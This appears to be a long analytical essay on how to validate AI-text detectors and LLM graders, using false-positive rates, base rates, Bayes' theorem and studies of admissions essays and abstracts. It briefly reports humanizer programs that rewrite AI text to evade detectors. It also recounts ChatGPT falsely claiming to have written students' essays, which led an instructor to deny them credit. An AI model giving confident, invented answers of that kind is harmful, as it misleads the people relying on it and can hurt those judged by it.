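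Staff try to confirm flags, but Bassett and colleagues find the usual methods circular. Searching a flagged essay for em dashes or the word "delve" relies on the assumption behind the detector, that people and models write differently. Several detectors may agree because they share a flaw, and Bassett and colleagues compare consulting them to consulting a group of phrenologists. A student may confess under pressure. If a teacher gives a chatbot the same assignment, its essay may resemble the student's because the assignment dictates much of the structure.

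A student who submits invented references has committed misconduct, whatever produced them, so the university does not have to determine whether AI was involved.

Bassett and colleagues also doubt that published test results apply to today's students. Turnitin, for example, tested its detector on 700,000 papers that students submitted before 2019. Those papers are almost certainly human-written, so they are useful for measuring false positives. But students now read a great deal of AI text and may pick up its style, so a detector could flag their own writing more often than it flagged the older papers.

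These are good reasons not to punish anyone on a flag alone. They do not show that a flag is worthless, partly because Bassett and colleagues set too high a standard for confirming one. They ask for conclusive evidence, yet they note that many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, where the evidence only has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues themselves describe a student's inability to discuss their own work as strong evidence that a university might use.

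They also say that detector results could never make misconduct more likely than not, even combined with stylistic clues, missing drafts and several other indicators. This seems to conflict with their own example, a detector that flags 1% of human-written papers and 90% of AI-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 papers, 90.9% of the flags are correct, and if it wrote only 10, 47.6% are correct. At those rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong when AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the papers.

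Bassett and colleagues answer that nobody knows the base rate. The exact probability is therefore unknown, but a university may still have good reason to think that more than 1.1% of its students' essays are AI-written. It will find it harder to know whether error rates measured in a test apply to those students.

They also confuse what is possible with what is likely. They cite Russell and colleagues' finding that people who often use AI for writing are very accurate at spotting AI text, but dismiss such detection as meaningless because a student could plausibly have written any text. A person could in principle produce any sequence of words, but some sequences are far more likely to come from a model.

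### Validating a tool whose single verdicts nobody can confirm

Testers can validate a tool even when nobody can verify its individual results. For example, an antibody test may indicate that a patient had a mild infection months ago, but there may be no way to confirm this now if nobody examined the patient at the time. Doctors can still use the result because laboratories have tried the test on blood from people with confirmed infections. For a new disease, laboratories can also try it on blood stored before the disease appeared.

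Old writing can show how often a detector wrongly flags human work as AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran detectors on 306 abstracts of academic papers published in 2013 to 2015, before language models could plausibly have written them. They also had a language model produce three new versions of each abstract, so they had human and AI texts on the same subjects. For 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, they reported how many the detectors flagged but did not call those flags false positives, because some of the abstracts' writers may have used AI.

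The comparison with medicine has limits. Stored blood samples represent uninfected people today fairly well, but old essays may not reflect how students write now. Some students also disguise AI text to evade a detector, while patients rarely try to defeat a blood test. Doctors often learn later, from a biopsy or the course of the illness, that a test was wrong, but a university may never find out which flagged essays were honest.

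To avoid relying on old essays, researchers could watch students write new ones. This would be expensive, and people may write differently under observation, but it would produce current texts of known origin. Bassett and colleagues' objection therefore applies more to the tests developers have run so far than to testing itself.

Even when a detector has been validated, a professor cannot tell from the test results which flags are false. A university that punished every student flagged by a well-tested detector could estimate how many of them were innocent, but not which ones. Bassett and colleagues are right that rereading the essays or running more software would not identify them. A professor can judge how seriously to take a flag before other evidence comes in only if the detector has relevant test results.

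Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, the result may not show whether a student broke the rules, because a score cannot distinguish AI drafting from AI polishing. Karr and colleagues, who had a model improve the prose of existing abstracts, add that a score cannot show how much of the ideas or analysis came from the author.

Detectors are easier to test than chatbots because they perform a fixed task. A tester can count a detector's errors, and the resulting rate has a clear meaning for similar texts. A chatbot does many jobs, and its error rate on one is a poor guide to its error rate on the others. But a chatbot's user can often check the particular claim that matters, while someone relying on a detector needs both good test results and evidence from outside the text.

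### Asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-written

Someone who asks a chatbot who wrote a text and acts on the reply without checking it makes both mistakes at once. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, got replies that it had written them, and told the class they would get no credit for the work. The university investigated and cleared several students, and one admitted using ChatGPT in the course.

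A chatbot cannot ordinarily look up what it wrote for someone else, so ChatGPT's answer that it had written the essays was generated like any other sentence. The lawyer in *Mata* had made a similar mistake by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, but he could have looked the case up in a law library. The instructor had no equivalent source to check for who had written an essay.

Bassett and colleagues reject asking a language model whether a text is AI-generated, citing work by Burger and colleagues (2025) that found language models unable to recognise their own output. Karr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, on the same abstracts as two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 46.7% of the abstracts published in 2013 to 2015, or about 143 of 306, while the commercial detectors flagged none.

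GPT-5 Nano also flagged 64.9% of the AI-written versions of these abstracts, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. With equal numbers of each, about 58% of the model's flags would be correct, compared with 50% if texts were flagged by coin toss.

Karr and colleagues also put the AI texts through a humanizer, a program that rewrites text to evade detection. The commercial detectors then missed at least 96% of them, but GPT-5 Nano still flagged 69.5% of those based on the older abstracts. An instructor who tested the three detectors only on humanized AI text would think GPT-5 Nano was the best, and wouldn't learn that it also tends to flag human writing without testing it on human writing too.

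These figures come from one small model. Karr and colleagues treat them as supplementary and do not publish the instruction they gave the model. A stronger model with a better instruction might do much better, but someone would have to test that combination on texts of known origin to find out. An instructor who asks whichever chatbot is available has no such test results, and may get a persuasive explanation along with the verdict.

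### Who vouches for the output

People also want to know who stands behind a statement, especially when they cannot check it themselves. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, the blogger TsviBT (2025) argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as its words, so two identical texts can deserve different responses if they were produced differently. Someone who makes a claim indicates that they have good reason to believe it, stakes some of their reputation on it and accepts questions about it. Others can trace a claim back to the person who first made it, and over time they learn whom to trust on which subjects.

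According to TsviBT, text from a language model has no person behind it, so someone who publishes it as their own leaves readers with nobody to question. TsviBT adds that people don't know enough to post a generated text until they have investigated its surprising claims, and by then they could write something better. There is little reason to post a text that contains nothing surprising.

This argument is weakest when applied to someone who has investigated. If they write badly or are working in a second language, a model's draft that they have checked may serve readers better than their own. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as the person changes more of the text. But someone can also have good grounds for words they did not write, and can answer questions about them. A lawyer who reads every case cited in an AI-drafted brief before signing it is vouching for it. Lawfare calls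 this adopting the words, which means knowingly presenting them as one's own. Feldman adopted the words in his brief without knowing enough to justify doing so.

Some texts serve their purpose only if they come from a particular person, however accurate they are. Bot Mutiny describes a police officer in England who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Checking the facts would not have fixed the problem, because such a statement is meant to convey what the victim has to say. Teachers set essays to find out what students can do, so an accurate essay from a chatbot defeats the purpose. This is why universities care so much about who wrote a text, whereas a court can strike out an invented citation without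 asking who or what produced it.

TsviBT's complaint applies less well to a detector's score, because nobody mistakes a score for a person's considered opinion. A score is closer to an instrument reading. Courts face a similar choice over whether to treat AI output as mechanical data or as human testimony, which Pace University calls a question of policy. Even for a business record, Pace University notes, a human custodian must testify that it is regular and trustworthy before a court accepts it under the usual exception to the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. By the same reasoning, someone who offers a detector's score as evidence should be able to explain how testers measured the detector's error rates, on what texts and at what threshold.

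Anyone with access to the result can confirm that Turnitin returned a score of 100%, but "This student used AI" is a claim about what the student did. A professor who makes that claim is vouching for it, and ought to have grounds beyond the score and be ready to answer the student's questions about them. Similarly, the prosecutor who cited *R v J* as an authority was asserting that the decision existed and supported her, when she could have reported only that a search had produced the name of a case.

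Tracing an assertion to its source also keeps people from counting the same evidence twice. TsviBT imagines someone who judges a woman harshly because two people have spoken against her, when both are relying on what a third person told them. An integrity office makes the same mistake if it treats a professor's report and a detector's score as two pieces of evidence when the score was the professor's only reason for suspicion.

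## Testing a tool before relying on it

A published accuracy figure helps an institution only if the test resembled the institution's own cases. A university that wants to act on a detector's flags can run its own validation, in this order:

1. Define what counts as a violation.
2. Collect texts of known origin from the population it will judge.
3. Set the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate.
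4. Choose a threshold that stays within that limit.
5. Measure both error rates for each group of writers and each type of text.
6. Repeat the test after every update to the tool.

The definition comes first because it determines, for example, whether flagging an essay that a student polished with a chatbot counts as an error. Setting the error limit before the threshold prevents anyone from simply accepting whatever error rate the tool has.

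### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, followed most of these steps with 7,462 applications submitted to a US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application includes at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's application deadline, so the researchers treated every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive.

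These essays make a good test set because they answer nearly the same questions as the later ones and come from people applying to the same programme. They were also private, so the detectors' developers probably did not train on them, as they may have done with published novels or journal abstracts.

The researchers tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both label a text as AI, human or mixed, and GPTZero adds a confidence level of low, medium or high. A user therefore sets the threshold by deciding which labels to act on. The table shows the share of essays flagged under each threshold in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

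| Labels counted as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 1.3%, 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8%, 0.6%, 1.0% | 4.0%, 2.9%, 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
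| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

The rates for applicants are higher because someone who submits five essays has five chances of a false flag. If each essay has a 0.3% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, close to the 1.4% that GPTZero produced in 2022. By the same arithmetic, a student who hands in 20 essays over a degree would have about a 6% chance of at least one false flag. A university that investigates people should therefore set its limit on false flags per person.

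Isley and colleagues tested detector settings before relying on one. They wanted an average false-positive rate below 1% of applicants, and only two settings met that target: GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence, at 0.8%, and Pangram's "AI" label, at 0.3%. They used the GPTZero setting for their main results. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56.1% of applicants, compared with 75.6% for GPTZero's loosest setting.

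How a tester prepares the text also affects the result. When the researchers removed headers and essay questions that applicants had left in their files, the label changed on 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), including 865 that changed from AI to something else. A teacher who pastes in the assignment question with the answer might get a flag that the answer alone would not, so a test should use files in the form that staff will submit.

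Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of 2022 applicants, well above the rate for the two earlier years and by more than chance would easily explain. Some applicants may have used the AI writing tools that existed before ChatGPT, in which case a few of the supposed false positives were correct. Isley and colleagues assume that such use was negligible. An institution can avoid this doubt by testing with older texts, but these will resemble current writing less.

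### Setting a cap on false accusations

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose a way to compare detectors whose scores mean different things. The user first sets a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate they will accept. The tester adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap on a collection of human writing, then compares how much AI text each detector misses. The user can equally set the cap on missed AI text instead.

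The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a matching set. The table gives the lowest and highest false-negative rates across the four models.

| Detector | Missed with a 0.5% cap | Missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
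| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's scores bunch at the extremes, so it flagged the same 14 human passages, about 0.7% of the total, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It looks excellent if the cap on false positives is 1%. But no threshold could clear those 14 passages without also clearing the AI text, so GPTZero could meet a 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing, which would make it useless. Because the choice of cap can change the result this much, a buyer should set it first.

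Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold on the same passages they used to report the results, which biases them in every detector's favor. A threshold that just meets a cap on one set of texts can exceed it on the next, so an institution should hold back some texts and test the chosen threshold on those. The collection was also too small for the strictest cap they tried, 0.01%. A single flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, the rate that three of the four detectors returned.

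When choosing a cap, it may help to convert the percentage into a number of essays. A university that scans 10,000 honest essays a year accepts up to 100 wrongly flagged essays under a 1% cap, and up to 10 under a 0.1% cap. It can then ask whether it has the staff to investigate that many properly, and what happens to a student whose case they get wrong.

### What a clean test can support

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in Karr and colleagues' study, but they may still flag some human writing. If a detector's true false-positive rate is *p*, the probability that it flags none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this probability falls to 5% at a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence.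 Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a detector flags none of 306 human-written abstracts, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is 3/306, or about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 human-written texts with no flags. One flag among them would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, which would put the limit at 0.6%. But the passages came from only 99 authors, five from each. If a detector tends to flag everything certain people write, the sample size is effectively 99, and up to 3% of writers could be affected. The errors on the admissions essays do not seem to have clustered this strongly, but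 a tester has to include many writers to find out.

The rule also doesn't cover kinds of text that weren't in the test. At a mid-range threshold, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1% of Jabarian and Imas's human-written passages, half of which came from novels published before 2000. In Epoch AI's test, it flagged 16 of 165 passages of more recent fiction (10%), compared with 1% each of blog posts and scientific writing. The detector may have changed between the tests, but someone who had read only the earlier result would have had no reason to expect the later one.

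The length of the text also matters. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. These figures are rough because they had only about 30 such reviews. Still, a test on full essays doesn't show how well a detector will work on a two-line answer.

### Text that a model has reworded

Karr and colleagues also had a language model reword each abstract. They told it to make at least some changes, improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. When the model instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

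Whether flagging a reworded abstract is an error depends on what counts as a violation. Karr and colleagues use the rewording to represent help that many guidelines allow, so they see flagging it as a risk to honest writers. But Isley and colleagues say that GPTZero's "AI written" label deliberately includes human text that AI has rewritten. By that definition, GPTZero correctly flagged 38% of the reworded abstracts and missed the other 62%.

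The detectors seem to measure how much of the wording came from a model. A single rewrite can replace most of an author's wording, even if the author did the research and wrote the first draft.

A stricter threshold does not solve this. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered Pangram's flag rate on the recent reworded abstracts only from 85% to 80%, and GPTZero's from 49% to 48%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a low cap on false positives would protect students who use tools such as Grammarly. That may hold for correcting grammar, which Karr and colleagues did not test separately, but it fails for rewording. At a threshold where Pangram flagged none of the old abstracts, and so met the strictest possible cap, it still flagged 64% of the reworded versions.

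An institution that permits rewording should add reworded texts to its test set of honest work and count every flag on them as an error. By these figures, neither detector's error rate would be close to acceptable. An institution that forbids rewording can count the same flags as successes if it has told students about the rule.

The unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of them and GPTZero 9%, with large differences between fields. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts but 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues warn institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. However, neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, which would be extremely unlikely if theological prose itself triggered flags at a rate anywhere near 27%. More use of AI by theologians, or a change in how they write, would better explain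 the difference.

### Whether detectors disadvantage non-native writers

The best-known charge of bias against AI detectors dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that the detectors of the time flagged, on average, 61.3% of a set of essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Researchers have since suggested that this happens because people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can resemble a model's output. Developers have replaced those detectors, so a policy should not present the figure as a current error rate.

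Isley and colleagues looked for the same gap in their pre-ChatGPT essays and found no evidence of it, either for international applicants or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. This is direct evidence on current commercial detectors and real applications. But the standard errors in their tables imply about 3,800 applicants in those three years, so only about 30 were falsely flagged at the chosen setting. With a group that size, they could have missed a modest gap, though one as large as the 2023 gap would have been obvious. People who apply to a competitive master's programme may also write better English than many students whose essays are run through a detector.

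A detector can err equally often on two groups and still flag one more than the other. In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If its error rates are the same for both groups, most of that gap reflects a difference in AI use. A university that finds more flags among its international students can't tell whether the detector is biased until it tests it on texts of known origin.

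Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared two versions of each document, because comparing two groups of writers mixes up language ability with subject, purpose and personal style. Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works, supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2025, each with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions.

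On the documents from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars, which compares how two language models rate a text, flagged almost nothing. Four simpler detectors, which measure how predictable the words are, flagged nearly everything. After editing, the share of manuscripts flagged fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. Another table in the paper shows changes in the same directions but of different sizes. For several detectors, scores changed more when the document had been edited more heavily.

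The study shows that human editing alone can change a detector's verdict. It is weaker evidence of bias against non-native writers, because the collection has no manuscripts by native writers for comparison. None of the 13 detectors was a leading commercial product, and Park and colleagues ran them without adjusting their thresholds. RoBERTa flagged 93% of human manuscripts, a threshold so badly set for academic prose that nobody who had applied a policy cap on false positives would use it.

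Together, the three studies suggest that bias depends on the detector and its settings, so finding bias in one product, or finding none, does not establish whether another is biased. A university with many non-native students needs enough old essays by such students in its test set to measure the false-positive rate for that group. By the rule of three, it takes 300 such essays with none flagged to support a rate below 1%.

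### Missed AI text and new versions

False-negative rates vary even more than false-positive rates, because they depend on how someone produced the AI text. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed 0% to 1% of passages that models wrote from a short, plain request. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For imitated scientific writing, they missed 25%, 24% and 29%. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would have lowered the overall miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

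A detector that catches text altered by one humanizer may miss text altered by another. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through the humanizer StealthGPT, and the detector Pangram still caught at least 95% of them in every genre. In 2026 Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, and Pangram missed more than 96%. The texts and the versions of Pangram also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was due to the humanizer, but a buyer who relied on the 2025 result would have greatly overestimated how much of the 2026 text Pangram would catch.

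These 2026 studies tested versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.2 of Pangram. Each set of error rates describes the version tested, and Epoch AI notes that developers can update a detector without notice. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. An institution can run a small audit of its own by keeping its test essays private, recording the version number with every result and rerunning the whole set after each update. It should also add text from new language models, since a detector that catches text from last year's models may miss text from newer ones.

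### Language models as classifiers and graders

People also use general-purpose language models to sort documents, mark essays and judge the answers of other models. These uses need the same validation, but with a sample that experts have labelled by hand instead of texts of known origin. Without it, people risk relying on a model like GPT-5 Nano, which flagged nearly half of the old abstracts that the commercial detectors did not flag.

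Rewording a language model's prompt can change its verdicts in the same way as moving a threshold. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to pick out weak research proposals and compared their verdicts with experts'. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and wrongly rejected none of the strong ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but rejected 25.6% of the strong ones. Anyone who rewrites a grader's prompt therefore needs to test the grader again.

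*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control robots and other physical devices, has a well-designed hand-labelled sample. Two experts separately marked 400 responses as passes or failures, then settled their disagreements. About half the responses were failures, so there were enough of each to measure how often a grader passed bad responses and how often it failed good ones. If 95% had been passes, a grader that passed everything would have looked 95% accurate. As a grader, GPT-5 agreed with the experts more often than the other four models tested. On the longer scenarios, it passed three of the 51 responses that the experts had failed (5.9%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

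Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged whether 200 actions were correct. One marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but they would have agreed on 94.6% by chance, so kappa was only 0.17. The researchers decided not to use correctness as a validated measure. If two experts cannot agree on a label, a model's agreement with either of them is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

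Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used one model to classify research papers on AI and a second to repeat the work. Their agreement on the main labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Where the two disagreed about whether a paper belonged in the study, human reviewers sided with the first model in 29 of 34 cases. This supports the first model's judgment on the disputed papers, but the review could not catch papers that both models misjudged in the same way. *aipsy-judge* (2026) is more cautious. It used three models to judge 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety, but it does not label any chatbot unsafe until a study with human raters has shown how accurate the models are.

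### A model grader that failed its test

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The question has no answer key, so they first had to make the human labels dependable. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

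Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the label on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model barely stood out from chance and the others did not.

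The test also exposed some of the causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same one, though there were only 18 such pairs. Someone who had only asked a model to rank proposals would have received plausible verdicts and no sign of either problem.

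A model that does poorly at one task may still do well at a related one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments for AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. An experiment's outcome shows whether its design was good, whereas *TASTE* measures agreement with experts who often disagree among themselves, so some of the models' shortfall on *TASTE* may come from the labels. But a laboratory that wants a model to choose between proposals still needs evidence from that task.

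A grader that fails may improve with training on the right labels. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of research ideas that scientists had rated. Developers train these models to score answers the way people would. Three models that lead a general ranking were close to chance at picking the idea scientists preferred. A model trained on scientists' ratings in biology picked the preferred idea 62% to 69% of the time, depending on whether the ideas were compared on feasibility, probability of success or novelty.

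### Correcting totals for known errors

Once a tester knows a classifier's error rates, they can correct the totals it produces. Let *f* be the share of texts that the classifier flags, *a* its false-positive rate and *m* its false-negative rate. The estimated true share is

(*f* − *a*)/(1 − *m* − *a*)

In 2025 GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the admissions essays. Its false-positive rate per essay was at most about 0.3% and usually lower. With a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the true share of AI-written essays would be about 33% if GPTZero missed a tenth of them, and about 42% if it missed three tenths. Isley and colleagues could not measure the false-negative rate because they did not know which recent applicants had used AI, and they describe their published figures as probable underestimates. The formula also assumes that the test's error rates hold for the new texts.

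Correcting a tool's errors can overturn a finding as well as adjust it. *DelegationBench* used a strict automatic rule to decide whether an agent's action matched the approved one. With that rule, two measures of behaviour had a strong negative correlation across models (−0.76). Two human reviewers accepted some actions that the rule had rejected. When the researchers used the reviewers' labels to correct each model's figures, the correlation weakened to −0.24, with an interval that included zero.

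## Working out what one flag proves

If a professor knows nothing about an essay except that a detector flagged it, the probability that AI wrote it is the detector's positive predictive value, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. Calculating this value requires the base rate as well as the detector's two error rates.

### From error rates to a probability

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 85% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. It flags 85 of the 100 AI essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 90% (85 of 94). If the false-positive rate is 5% instead, the detector wrongly flags 45 human essays, and the positive predictive value is 65% (85 of 130). If the false-positive rate is 1% but AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector flags 17 of those and about 10 of the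 other 980, and the positive predictive value is 63%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answers as a formula. The probability that an essay is both AI-written and flagged can be worked out in two ways, which must agree:

*P*(flag) × *P*(AI | flag) = *P*(AI) × *P*(flag | AI)

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing both sides by *P*(flag) leaves the probability the professor wants. A flag can fall on an AI essay or a human one, so *P*(flag) is the sum of those two cases. With base rate *b*, false-positive rate *a* and false-negative rate *m*, the positive predictive value is

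*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*a*]

In the first example this is 0.085/(0.085 + 0.009), or about 90%. The table gives the value for other base rates, again for a detector that catches 85% of AI essays.

| Base rate | 0.1% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 63% | 26% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% | 65% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 97% | 88% |

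Reading a 1% false-positive rate as a 99% chance of guilt is the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates it with a blood match that 5% of unrelated people would share. If the defendant was 1% likely to be the source before the test, the match raises that to only about 17%, not the 95% that the fallacy gives. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gets almost the same answer for a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are correct when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% when AI wrote half of them.

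The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss a match as worthless because many innocent people would match too. Vanderbilt University came close to this. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that the university had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, calculated that a 1% false-positive rate implied about 750 false flags, and switched the detector off. That number is a good reason to worry about harm to students, but it does not show how far to trust one flag. If AI wrote a tenth of the papers and the detector caught 85% of those, there would be 675 false flags and 6,375 correct ones.

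### Choosing a base rate

Do, who runs an education technology company, cites a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. The share of UK undergraduates who said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If we use these shares as base rates with the 85% and 1% above, the positive predictive value rises from 72% to 92%, so a flag from the same detector would have been more likely to be correct in 2026.

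These are not quite the right figures, because the survey counted students rather than essays. A student who pasted in AI text once counts as much as one who always does, so the share of essays with AI text would be lower. Some students may also not have admitted doing this. In other settings the base rate is much higher. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. A professor who has no good estimate can calculate the result for a low and a high base rate and see whether the difference matters.

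The base rate must also describe the essays that staff scan. If a teacher scans only essays that already seem suspicious, a larger share of them may be AI-written, which would make a flag more likely to be correct. But the teacher has already used that suspicion to raise the base rate, so cannot count it again as separate evidence.

The false-negative rate affects how much a flag proves much less than the false-positive rate does. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that in Jabarian and Imas's tests, GPTZero missed roughly 0% to 2% of AI text and Originality.ai 10% to 40%. With a base rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the positive predictive value is 92% for a detector that misses 2% of AI essays and 87% for one that misses 40%. The share of AI text that a vendor advertises its product can catch is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe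 a flag.

### What "98% AI" means on a report

Schnell points out that the figure in a report of "98% AI" could be a rescaled model score, a percentile, a measure of similarity or the share of sentences that look AI-written, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text. GPTZero estimates the probability of each of its three labels and reports the most likely one, while other reports describe how much of the text the detector attributes to AI.

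A result of that kind put the $10,000 Caine Prize under review in October 2026, just after the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza had won it for a short story. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classed the whole story as AI-generated, apart from an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). That result described how much of the story Pangram classed as AI-generated. It did not mean that Kundizeza was almost 100% likely to have used AI. He denied using it, and by early December NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) described him as cleared.

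Even when a detector's score is a true probability, it depends on the mix of texts the developer used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer uses equal numbers of human and AI essays, and adjusts the scores so that 98% of the essays scoring "98%" are AI-written. That score is then 49 times as common among AI essays as among human ones. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, there are nine human essays for each AI one, so an essay with that score has about an 84% chance of being AI-written. If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the chance is 50%. No score can justify certainty if a person could have written the text.

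The probability that a student cheated can be lower than the probability that AI produced the wording. Schnell separates the claims that a text resembles AI writing, that a model produced it, that a particular student used AI, and that the student broke the rules. Each requires more evidence than the one before. If 90% of flagged essays are AI-written but a fifth of those students had permission for what they did, only 72% of the flagged essays involve a violation.

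### Many essays by one student

If the false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of getting at least one false flag. At a university with 10,000 such students, about 3,300 would get at least one false flag, and about 600 of them two or more. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a student's chance of getting at least one falls to 4%.

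Anyone reviewing a student's record should therefore also count the unflagged essays. A student who used AI for all 40 essays would get about 34 flags from a detector that catches 85%, so a single flag does not fit that pattern. The student could still have used AI for only the flagged essay, or the flag could be false, since a third of honest students would get at least one false flag.

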